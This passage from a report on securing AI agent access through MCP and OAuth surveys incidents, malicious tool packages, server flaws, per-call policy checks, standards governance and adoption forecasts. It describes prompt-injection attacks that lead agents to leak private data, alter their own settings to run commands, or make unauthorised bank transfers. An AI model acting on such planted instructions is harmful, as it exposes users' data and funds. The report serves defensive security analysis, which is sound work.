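
In the GitHub case, an agent whose token was limited to the game's repository could not have read the others. Invariant Labs recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, but notes that fixed token permissions often get in the way of useful work. Many people connect an agent so that it can work across several projects.

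Even the narrowest useful access token has to let the agent do its task. Suppose a company lets an agent read suppliers' invoices and pay up to £500 for each. If a fraudster sends a false invoice for £400 and the agent pays it, the payment is within the limit. Lowering the limit to £100 would reduce the loss, but it would not help the agent recognise the fraud, and the agent could no longer pay most genuine invoices.

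Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The GitHub agent had all three. Ordinary OAuth scopes grant permissions separately. If an agent has permission to read private files and to post publicly, these scopes cannot prevent it from doing both in the same task.

### Dishonest tools

In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the email delivery service Postmark, was secretly copying every message to an outside server. Postmark had not made the package. The package's developer had published 15 harmless versions under Postmark's name on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, before adding one line of code that copied the emails. The copied emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

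The attack through the Postmark-MCP package was real, but nobody knows how many emails it captured. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, sending a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of only about 1,643 downloads, which is little more than one week at Koi's rate. If that is right, the package was probably less established than Koi suggested.

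The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, which prevented new installations but left existing copies running. OAuth would not have prevented the theft, because users had authorised the package to send email and hidden recipients are an ordinary email feature. Checking the agent's tool calls would also have missed it, because the agent asked for a normal message and the package added the extra recipient afterwards.

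The ClawHavoc attack in early 2026 involved far more tools. It targeted the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. Skills are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) summarises a Cisco investigation that found more than 824 malicious skills, about 20% of the registry. They contained prompt injections, code that gave attackers remote control of the user's machine, and code that stole access tokens.

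These figures are numbers of skills, and Uchibeke does not report how many people installed them or how quickly the registry removed them. Tokens tied to a private key would have been harder to use elsewhere, as they would have been in the Drift theft. But a malicious skill running on the user's machine might be able to use the key there, and narrow permissions would not stop it from misusing whatever access the agent had.

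### Flaws in honest software

Asana, a project management software company, launched its MCP server on 1 May 2025. A bug in the code could let users see other organisations' tasks, comments and uploaded files. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that it affected about 1,000 customers. Asana found the flaw itself on 4 June, and UpGuard (2025) reports no sign that anyone had exploited it or viewed another customer's data. Asana told customers 12 days later, on 16 June. The server was back the next day, according to Lyons, and customers had to reconnect manually.

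Asana's server could use OAuth to identify the user making a request, but its own code still had to limit the results to what that user was allowed to see. Any web service can fail to enforce such limits. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training guide, points out that an MCP server is a web API with the same weaknesses as any other. One example is a server that hides a tool from some users but still runs it if they call it.

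The flaw in mcp-remote was in its OAuth code. Many early AI applications could connect only to local servers, and mcp-remote let them reach remote ones. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports more than 437,000 downloads of it. When a remote server required a login, mcp-remote requested the login page's address from the server and opened it on the user's computer. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) showed that a malicious server could reply with a specially written address that made the computer run a command instead.

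On Windows, this gave the attacker full control over the command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over what they did. JFrog rated the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The maintainer had released a corrected version by the time JFrog published its findings on 9 July 2025. MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) listed no known exploitation that day. The attack happened before the user reached a consent page, so neither a narrow scope nor a careful user could have stopped it at that stage.

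### Caller identity confusion

Some MCP servers log in to an outside service once and then use that access for anyone who calls them. For example, a server might connect to a company's Slack account when it starts up and let any program that can reach the server read the company's messages. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. It is a form of the confused deputy problem.

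A paper published in March 2026 analysed the source code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The analysis software found the code that runs when an agent calls a tool and traced it to sensitive operations, such as changing a file. It then looked for a check on whether that particular caller had permission. If the code contained authorisation logic but its effect was unclear, the software ran the server and tested whether a call succeeded.

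They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. But their breakdown lists only 2,554 as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the 5,400 servers in the breakdown, 52.7% were insecure. Among the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, a sign of popularity, 43 were insecure.

| Problem | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorisation check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
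| Checks during use that rely on stored information or are incomplete | 1,639 |

These counts add up to more than 2,846 across the study's categories, so some servers evidently had more than one problem. The software may also have labelled some secure servers as insecure, because in a sample of 100 projects it detected only 92.3% of the authorisation in Python servers and 90.1% in the others.

The more important limit is that the researchers studied code, mostly without knowing how people had deployed it. An attacker has to be able to reach the server after a legitimate user has logged in, and someone who runs a server on their own laptop for a single assistant may have good reason to store one login. The 46.4% is therefore not the share of servers an outsider could break into. The researchers found more direct evidence of danger in a smaller check of 87 popular MCP projects, 8 of which had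 authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

OAuth rules would help more with this failure than with the others. A remote server that checks the token on every request, and acts only with the requesting user's rights, does not let one caller use another's access. But adding OAuth is not enough if the server still uses one powerful Slack account for everyone. Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers, not the MCP specification.

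### The dispute over launch commands

A host application starts a local MCP server with a command, such as one that tells Python to run a particular file. MCP's official software development kits run whatever command the application gives them. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run.

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in the official software. OX Security ran its own commands on six live commercial platforms and found serious flaws in ten named products, only three of which it listed as patched. The settings page in Letta, a service for building agents, offered only remote servers, but a logged-in user could alter the request to submit a launch command. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool, let people submit launch commands without logging in, and OX Security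 found more than 915 copies of it on the public internet.

According to OX Security, Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and a secure default, and that application developers were responsible for checking what they passed to the kit. On this view, configuration is trusted because someone who controls the settings on their own computer can already run any program there. Letta and LangFlow created the danger by letting other people choose which commands ran on the companies' or users' machines.

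OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the official kits, which would protect many applications at once. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four proposals, each with a different cost:

- **Commands declared in advance.** Developers would have to list the commands their servers need, and users could no longer add an unlisted server freely.
- **A list of permitted commands.** This could break legitimate servers and might protect little. Flowise, another agent-building tool, already had such a list, and OX Security got around it in one step by using a permitted program to start a forbidden one.
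- **A "dangerous mode" setting.** Developers would have to turn it on before building commands from users' input. Existing applications that do so would stop working until their developers added it.
- **Verified developers in marketplaces.** Registries would have to check identities and signed security information. OX Security got a harmless test package into 9 of 11 registries, so better checks seem worthwhile, but they would not fix applications like LangFlow.

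Anthropic has the better argument about where the fault lies. The application can check whether a command came from the computer's owner or a stranger, but the development kit cannot. OX Security also overstates the scale of the problem. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers extrapolated the 200,000 figure from 7,000 servers they found. Starting a server locally is a vulnerability only if an outsider can influence the command.

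OX Security has the better argument about the warning, because when developers of ten products make similar mistakes, the shared software should make the danger harder to overlook. The "dangerous mode" setting would require only one line of code in each affected application, and it would make the developer decide whether to trust the input. Some developers would still turn it on without thinking, and it would not filter out harmful commands.

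Trusting configuration is also harder to justify when an agent can edit it. OX Security used a prompt injection to make the agent in the code editor Windsurf add a launch command to its own settings, and the editor then ran the command. The user first had to copy a prompt from a malicious website, but the attack needed no approval after that. Windsurf could have prevented this by requiring the user's consent before any change to those settings.

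OAuth would have prevented few of these failures. Requiring a login would have kept strangers out of LangFlow, but the attacker in Letta was already logged in. MCP's authorisation framework also covers only remote servers.

### Checks on individual tool calls

Some developers now add a second check between the agent and its tools. Separate software compares each action the model requests with written rules before the action goes ahead. For example, a rule might allow payments only to listed suppliers. The model plays no part in this check, so a prompt injection cannot create an exception to the rules.

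Uchibeke tested this approach with a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. Under a loose policy with high limits, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In 202 attempts the model never tried to make a transfer, and the policy blocked only five more. Under a strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

The strict result mainly shows that the software enforced its rules, because that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of zero. The agent could not make legitimate payments either. A harder test would measure how much fraud a policy stops while still allowing legitimate payments. Two other limitations are that Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software and that participants chose which level to attempt.

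Speed does not seem to be much of an obstacle. The cloud version took a median of 53 milliseconds to reach a decision, excluding network time, while most tools take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds to run. Writing rules that separate good actions from bad ones is harder. Uchibeke's system judged each call on its own, so an agent could split one forbidden payment into several permitted ones.

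Other systems have produced encouraging but limited results. Uchibeke reports that PCAS, a security policy compiler, raised agents' compliance with their rules from 48% to 93%. ceLLMate, which restricts web-browsing agents, blocked all 12 attacks in a test and increased response times by 7–15%. Twelve attacks are too few to show how it would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

Rules can also cover a sequence of calls. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped the attack in its GitHub demonstration but would also prevent legitimate work that involves two repositories. In August 2025, eleven weeks after the demonstration, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, tokens and other credentials. That addresses a common kind of leak, but a credential scanner would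 probably miss private details such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

Checking a call before it runs may not be enough if the call gives the agent new powers. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to rent a cloud computer and receives one with administrator access to other systems. Zhu and Wang's software withholds each new resource until it has checked what the resource can do. It can also let an agent either read sensitive data or publish, but not both. In their main test, it accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. These were prepared cases, so they test whether the software follows its rules more than whether it can withstand a determined attacker.

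### Asking the user

Applications can also ask the user to confirm each action. Claude Desktop did this by default at the time of the GitHub demonstration, so a careful user could have refused to publish the pull request. But the researchers told DevClass that they suspected many users chose "always allow" (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). They did not measure how many did, or how often people who read each request would notice a harmful one.

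Frequent confirmations also reduce the benefit of using an agent, since someone has to stay at the computer to answer them. Confirmations may work better if they cover only actions that are hard to undo or that send private data elsewhere, and if they show exactly what the agent will send. In the GitHub case, "Allow the agent to open a pull request?" would have sounded routine, but a preview of the pull request would have shown the user's salary.

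## Who is writing the rules for agent access

Developers still decide whether an MCP server requires a login and whether an AI application needs approval before it acts. Several organisations are writing specifications and advice for developers, but most cannot enforce them.

| Body | What it writes | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's maintainers | The protocol and its official software kits | The contents of the next version and the kits' default behaviour |
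| Agentic AI Foundation | Budgets and membership rules for MCP and five other projects | Which projects and members it accepts |
| IETF | OAuth and other internet standards | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires its standards |
| OpenID Foundation | Profiles of OAuth, and tests for them | Which deployments may claim its certification |
| NIST, a US standards agency | Advice on identifying agents | Nothing from private companies |
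| European Union | Laws on software products and personal data | Security measures, backed by fines |

### The Agentic AI Foundation

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a new body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. The AAIF houses five other projects, including Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google that lets agents communicate with one another.

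Companies buy membership of the AAIF at different levels. Its charter allows at most eight platinum members, and AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the launch. Each appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and considers new projects, and one to the technical committee.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the board with the boards of two other Linux Foundation bodies. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, which runs applications in the cloud, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts software for building AI models.

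| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One for every five members, up to three | One for every three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One for every ten members, up to three | One for every ten members, up to three |
| Board seats for people from the technical projects or committees | None | Four | One |

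During a three-year start-up period, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the AAIF's charter, increases to the limit on platinum members and the admission of new projects. They have this power because they contributed the founding projects. Neither of the other foundations seems to have a similar veto.

Joining the AAIF did not change who runs MCP. Its two lead maintainers hold their positions for life, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. In October 2026 every MCP leader worked for one of the AAIF's eight platinum members, and one lead maintainer also chaired the AAIF's technical committee. Contributors cannot remove a leader. At PyTorch, by contrast, a large majority of the core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer, and Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member committee for two-year terms.

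Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's leaders could abuse this power, though they do not claim that anybody has. The leaders could favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors or reject security measures that their employers dislike. In the April 2026 dispute over launch commands, for instance, one of OX Security's proposals would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published a description of it in a set format. Anthropic had good reasons to refuse, but the people who would bear the risk had no vote on the decision.

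### The case for a few decision-makers

A small group can change a protocol quickly. MCP's maintainers added OAuth in March 2025 and tied tokens to individual servers less than three months later, whereas OAuth 2.1 has been in draft since 2020. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power could improve security if the leaders prioritise it.

The AAIF's start-up period is the only part of this arrangement with an end date, and MCP's two lead maintainers would have to propose any reduction in their own authority. These terms weaken another argument supporters could make, that a fast-growing project needs stable leadership and can share power later.

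Dissatisfied contributors are free to copy the code and start a rival protocol, but this would be difficult because many of the companies that could support a rival already back MCP. There were also more than 70,000 possible MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after its release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten contributors appoints most leaders, usually for two years. The committee's members are drawn at random from contributors who meet conditions such as regular attendance. Twenty eligible contributors can petition to start the process of removing a leader.

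Open participation has not given everyone equal influence at the IETF. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of its drafts. Participants formally represent only themselves, but companies pay some of them to take part full-time. Critics say that a confrontational style keeps non-profit organisations out. Large companies have a strong voice in both the IETF and MCP, so the IETF's clearest advantage is that contributors can hold its leaders to account.

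### The July vote on a new working group

The IETF's work on agents started informally. An IETF blog post describes a November 2025 side meeting in Montreal that produced a rough charter for a possible working group. On 18 March 2026, a larger session reviewed the many separate efforts, including those at other organisations. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, this session was meant to identify work the IETF could take on, not to form a group.

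Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba made the formal proposal on 23 July, at a session in Vienna called agentproto. They wanted a protocol to keep track of an agent's task across several companies and kinds of media. In one of their examples, a user who has asked an agent to book a business trip says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The agent then has to stop one part of the work, which may involve several other programs, without disturbing the rest. They also wanted to write a framework showing how the protocol would fit with OAuth and other standards.

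The draft minutes from the IETF (2026) record eight shows of hands, none of them binding.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
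| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Many people evidently wanted a group, but not the one proposed. Stephen Farrell thought the scope could be smaller and suggested dropping the framework. He pointed out that agents would have to pass along very complicated authorisation information, and that nobody had shown they could do so safely. He wanted the group to wait until someone had shown this, then fill any remaining gaps. Brian Trammell also wanted a smaller scope, limited to the few basic elements that agents need and existing protocols lack.

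Another participant, Santosh Pallagatti, asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their software on a new IETF layer when both protocols already managed long tasks at scale. But the MCP version released five days later removed sessions from the protocol.

The last two rows show that more than three times as many people offered to work on documents as offered to implement them. Fewer people answered the implementation question, which the chairs added during the session, so the real gap may be smaller. It still matters, because a proposal to change MCP needs a working prototype, and a specification that few people plan to implement is unlikely to affect how agents get access.

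Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from the 1980s, when international standards bodies developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) as an alternative to the internet's TCP/IP. European governments and companies such as IBM supported OSI, but its specifications were so complex that developers struggled to make their products work together. TCP/IP already worked and was spreading. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. The IETF maintained TCP/IP, the protocol that won. Among agent protocols, MCP is now the one with working software and users, as TCP/IP was then.

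The people behind agentproto hope to avoid competing with MCP and A2A by building something both can use. They acknowledge in their IETF slides that the group could coordinate with those projects but "cannot direct" them. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, the request for the July session, relies on people who take part in both the group and those projects to pass information between them. Someone from MCP had already suggested a change to the charter, which is a good sign for cooperation.

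After the vote, the IETF planned a new mailing list and further work on the scope. An IETF agenda from November lists agentproto as related work, alongside established groups such as OAuth, but does not show whether agentproto had become a working group itself.

### OAuth's own plans for agents

Suresh Krishnan, one of Agentproto's proponents, told the July session that he expected the OAuth working group, not Agentproto, to decide what an agent may do.

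That group had proposed a new charter in May. The IESG's *WG Review* (2026) lists "authorization of automated agents working on behalf of users" as planned work, including cases where an agent deals with several organisations, but the milestones give no date for it. The charter was still open for comment at that point, and the steering group had not decided whether to approve it.

In September the OAuth group began a series of online meetings on whether its older assumptions still hold. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026), by a consultant who follows identity standards, describes the first proposal the group discussed. The proposal would tie access tokens to a key, as DPoP does, but use an existing standard for signing web requests. Flanagan cautions that the group can discuss a proposal without adopting it.

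Two other IETF groups have narrower jobs, according to *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026). Web Bot Auth is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity to websites. The AI Preferences group is developing a format for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. The format will not identify the programs that visit a site or check whether they follow the publisher's preferences.

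### AIMS: combining existing standards

The proposal that had moved furthest within the IETF by December was the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that many developers are reinventing security methods because they do not know about existing ones. Their draft treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program, and combines standards that companies already use for other workloads. A company's expenses agent might work like this:

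1. **Check.** When the agent starts, the company's identity system examines its software and the machine it runs on.
2. **Identity.** The system gives the agent a unique identifier and a credential that expires soon and is tied to a private key.
3. **Delegation.** An employee uses OAuth to let the agent act on their behalf.
4. **Call.** The agent proves to the expenses service that it holds the private key. The service considers both the agent's identity and the employee's permission before it decides whether to allow the request.
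5. **Monitoring.** The company watches what the agent does and can change or withdraw its access.

This is stricter than MCP's rules, which still allow bearer tokens. Kasselman and colleagues also call fixed API keys an "antipattern", or bad practice, because they are bearer credentials that usually last a long time and are hard to replace. Many of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues scanned used a fixed token or key.

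AIMS probably suits companies that run their own agents better than individuals who install an assistant on a laptop, since somebody has to operate the identity system. The June draft also leaves many choices open, including which of several permitted credential formats to use and how to check an agent before issuing a credential. As with OAuth 2.0, two companies might both follow AIMS and still have to write extra code to connect their agents.

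The June draft has six authors, who work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. AWS and OpenAI are also platinum members of the AAIF, so these companies still influence work that moves to the IETF.

By December the draft was called "draft-ietf-wimse-aims", according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). Under the IETF's naming custom, this means that the Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group had adopted it. The group deals with how programs prove their identity to one another. The June version aimed only for Informational status, so it would be only advice even if the IETF published it.

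### Two proposals called AAuth

Two other proposals, developed independently, are both called AAuth. One, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. The other is a protocol by Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0. Flanagan says it is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, the body behind FAPI.

Hardt told the July session that his AAuth uses a "mission" to give context to many interactions that share a single goal. For a business trip, one mission might cover an airline, a hotel and a calendar. The mission could help the airline understand why the agent is making a booking, whereas an ordinary OAuth scope shows only that the agent is allowed to make one.

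Ted Hardie warned at the same session that developers should keep tokens that link a request to a mission separate from tokens that authorise an action. The distinction matters for prompt injection because a malicious web page could mislead an agent into attaching its genuine mission to a harmful request. A service would still need a rule about which actions fit the mission.

These proposals reflect a disagreement about whether OAuth suits agents at all. In July, Kathleen Moriarty said that people had found it did not fit. Kasselman and colleagues think existing standards can meet most of agents' needs, and that combining them will show where new ones are needed. Their approach seems the safer starting point, since developers can use OAuth now and nobody has yet shown that a replacement would stop a misled agent. The OpenID Foundation cannot force anyone to use AAuth either, but it has experience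 building tests that expose faulty implementations, which would help if its work leads to a new specification.

### Identifying an agent without exposing its user

In November the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports a discussion about what an OAuth client identifier refers to. It may identify a piece of software, such as an assistant that millions of people use, or one running copy of it. The two are harder to tell apart when an agent creates a second agent to do part of a task. A service may need to know which copy made a request, who is responsible for it, or only whether it has permission.

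Another session that week, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), considered how to trace what agents do with the authority people give them. The IETF agenda set aside time for a draft charter and for examples from consumers and companies but barred presentations of technical solutions, so the work was at an early stage.

Such records could help decide who should pay if an agent exceeds its user's budget or discloses confidential information. The same issue had come up at the July session, where Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit also needs to identify a lasting owner who is responsible for the agent.

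The same records could harm the user's privacy. In an example from Flanagan, someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Those instructions reveal much more than a visit to an airline's website does. If several services share one identifier for the agent, they could also combine what they know about its user. An airline does not need the user's whole history to check that an agent may buy a ticket, so a standard could let the agent prove only that it has permission.

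### Advice from governments and security groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues report that the initiative has so far supported a paper on agent identity and authorisation and a request for public comments on agent security. They welcome its engagement with protocols that companies have developed, because a slower, separate government process could end up like OSI.

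NIST has also begun a series of posts on the subject. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for the kind of system that AIMS describes. These posts may influence what companies buy and build, but they do not require anyone to secure an MCP server.

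The same is true of the lists published by OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software weaknesses. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first. A customer can ask a supplier how it deals with each item, which gives the list some influence on contracts.

### Laws that reach tool servers

Some binding law applies to agent tools, though none of it was written for MCP. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it appropriately, whatever software they use. One company in the study by Zhou and colleagues left a customer database open to strangers through an MCP server. A company subject to the regulation would probably break it by doing the same.

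The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software products, including protection against unauthorised access. Its main requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. A local MCP server that a company sells as downloadable software would probably count as a product, but free software that a hobbyist shares with no commercial purpose would not. Most servers that companies offer purely as online services would not count either, unless a product they sell depends on them. The Act therefore probably won't cover many of the remote servers that researchers found without authentication.

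Neither law requires a company to use OAuth or follow MCP's authorisation rules. A company could in principle satisfy both laws with a carefully guarded fixed key, which AIMS advises against.

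## What the record predicts about timing and form

OAuth's history is a useful guide to MCP's future only if it would also have been one for MCP's first two years. We can check this by asking what someone who knew OAuth's history, but nothing about AI agents, could reasonably have predicted when MCP came out in November 2024.

### A test on MCP's first two years

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
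|---|---|---|
| The first version will leave security to developers | It had no authorisation rules, and authorisation is still optional | Right |
| Flaws will appear early, in parts that nobody has tested under the new conditions | Malicious servers could reuse tokens, and automatic registration accepted attackers' return addresses | Right |
| Old methods will stay for compatibility | Automatic registration still works after its deprecation | Right |
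| Large providers will decide what people can use | Microsoft's login service determined which assistants could reach one of its servers | Mostly right |
| The first authorisation rules will take about a year | They took four months | Wrong |
| Attackers will mainly steal tokens or trick users into approving false apps | The best-documented failures involved planted text, dishonest tools and faulty code | Mostly wrong |

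Four correct predictions out of six is less impressive than it sounds, because it is easy to choose good predictions once the outcome is known. The first three would also have been right about many technologies unrelated to OAuth.

The July 2026 version had compatibility as a stated aim, and its release candidate announcement presented a formal deprecation policy as a way to change the protocol "without breaking what you've built" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even older requirements spread slowly. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says people still widely omit two protections that date from June 2025: naming the intended server when requesting a token, and checking that name when the token arrives.

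InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) gives an example of a large provider deciding when its customers can use a recommended method. In August 2026 Microsoft released a remote MCP server for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects. Claude, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor could not connect to it because Microsoft's login service, Entra, supported neither automatic registration nor client metadata documents. MCP's maintainers had recommended metadata documents nine months earlier, but Microsoft's customers had to wait for Entra to support them. The prediction is only mostly right, because anyone can still put a server online without a login.

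Somebody who remembered the Google Docs worm might have expected dishonest tools, but nothing in OAuth's history suggested an important kind of attack, in which a sentence in a bug report could redirect a properly authorised program. Dhamsania cites a comparison of the US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance on MCP with OWASP's list of ten MCP risks, which found that only two of the ten lie in the text an agent reads. The other eight include credentials, permissions and identity, where OAuth's history is relevant. This makes the omission look smaller, but a count of categories does not show which of them cause the most harm.

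### MCP's place on the five milestones

| Milestone | MCP | Comparable OAuth interval |
|---|---|---|
| First common specification | November 2024, with authorisation rules four months later | 13 months from the first talks to OAuth 1.0 |
| First flaw found in the specification itself | By June 2025, within eight months of launch | 16 months after OAuth 1.0 |
| Formal standard | Not reached | 29 months from the first draft of OAuth 2.0 |
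| Shut-off of the insecure method | Not reached | About 33 months for Twitter |
| Consolidated security advice | Partly reached, for MCP's own authorisation rules | 3 months after OAuth 2.0, then over 12 years |

MCP's much shorter intervals in the first two rows are not directly comparable with OAuth's, because MCP's maintainers could borrow methods that OAuth's designers had to invent. PKCE was more than nine years old when MCP adopted it in March 2025, and the server-name check was more than four years old when MCP's July 2026 version required clients to use it. The 20 months from MCP's launch to that version therefore measure how long it took to select and combine existing defences. Two of the borrowed parts, OAuth 2.1 and client metadata documents, are still drafts.

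Researchers already knew how a malicious server could misuse a token, and the IETF had published a fix, so the early discovery of a flaw in MCP does not show that its design was worse.

The British banks are a fairer comparison because they also built on OAuth. Their shared specifications took 11 months, so MCP was still quick at four months.

MCP's software kits also change quickly. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four main kits supported the July version by the end of its first day. But releasing a new kit does not update servers that are already running.

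Monthly downloads of the kits quadrupled during 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*. New servers can start with better software, but each one that starts without a login adds to the number that somebody must later change.

Developers did make one replacement quickly. Within a year, most had adopted MCP's new way of exchanging messages with remote servers. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes the new method as more flexible, so developers had their own reason to switch. Adding a login, by contrast, mostly makes work for the server's operator.

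### From intervals to dates

These differences suggest that writing rules will take less time than it did in the past, but replacing old software will take about as long. The resulting dates, and the probabilities given for them later, are the author's inferences and do not come from any source.

The best guides to how long replacement takes are the UK's 26 months and Twitter's 33. For IETF documents, the best guides are the 2013 collection of OAuth threats, which took at least 18 months from a working group draft, and OAuth 2.0, which took 29. Cutting both by a third gives 12 and 19 months for a fast process. A larger cut would be hard to justify, because IETF groups still have to reach rough consensus. The slow end of each range is 29 months, the time OAuth 2.0 took.

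| Change | Starting point | Interval added | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hosts block remote servers without authentication | March 2025 (first OAuth rules) to July 2026 (latest rules) | 26 to 33 months | May 2027 to April 2029 |
| Major hosts refuse fixed keys | A ban in MCP's September 2027 or March 2028 version | 26 to 33 months | November 2029 to December 2030 |
| The IETF publishes consolidated advice on agent access | September 2026, when a working group had adopted AIMS | 12 to 29 months | September 2027 to February 2029 |
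| The IETF publishes a standard for delegation through several agents | A working group's adoption of a draft, assumed for March 2027 | 19 to 29 months | October 2028 to August 2029 |

Restrictions on fixed keys will come later because MCP does not yet forbid them and someone first has to write that rule. Fixed keys are also common. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated each agent as having its own identity.

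There are several reasons to distrust these dates, and they do not all point the same way.

### Few cases, many of them related

Four main cases are a small basis for a forecast, and they share companies, specifications and people. Dick Hardt, for example, worked on OAuth 2.0, OAuth 2.1 and one of the AAuth proposals. If these people and companies share habits that others lack, the intervals may not apply to protocols that others develop.

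The replacement intervals also come only from cases where a company or regulator could force a shut-off. The hosts can refuse connections from their own products, as Twitter could for its API, but they compete with one another and may not want to be the first to block a popular server. This makes the forecasts less certain and the late end of each shut-off range later.

### Actions chosen at run time

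Because an agent chooses its actions during the task, permissions set beforehand are often too broad to be safe or too narrow to be useful. Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can respond differently to the same input, so verifying an agent's identity does not guarantee how it will behave.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call when the agent makes it. Their method combines a record of who gave authority to whom with a record of where the agent's information came from. Suppose a stranger's email persuades an agent to forward a private file. The first record shows no problem, because the user did let the agent send files. The second shows that the request came from the stranger's email, which gives the system a reason to refuse.

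The second record is hard to keep accurate because the model reads all its input as one run of text. Surapani and colleagues list enforcement during a task as one of the main unresolved gaps.

In AIMS, the IETF's draft on agent identity, Kasselman and colleagues treat the translation of a task in ordinary language into a set of permissions as out of scope. They say that a click on "allow" inside an assistant is not enough, and that the authorisation server must issue a matching grant. But they acknowledge that the existing protocol for asking a user outside the browser does not suit confirmations halfway through a task.

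None of this has to delay the shut-offs, since a host can block an open server without knowing how to judge individual actions. But it does make complete security advice harder to write, so the late end of that forecast should be most of a year later, and the first version will probably need substantial revision, as the 2013 advice on OAuth did.

### Delegation through several agents

OAuth was designed for a user who gives one client access to one service. Agents can pass work to other agents, as in this example:

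1. A user lets a travel assistant spend up to £800 on a trip.
2. The assistant asks another company's hotel agent to book a room for up to £300.
3. The hotel agent asks a payment agent to pay £280.
4. The payment agent sends the request to the user's bank.

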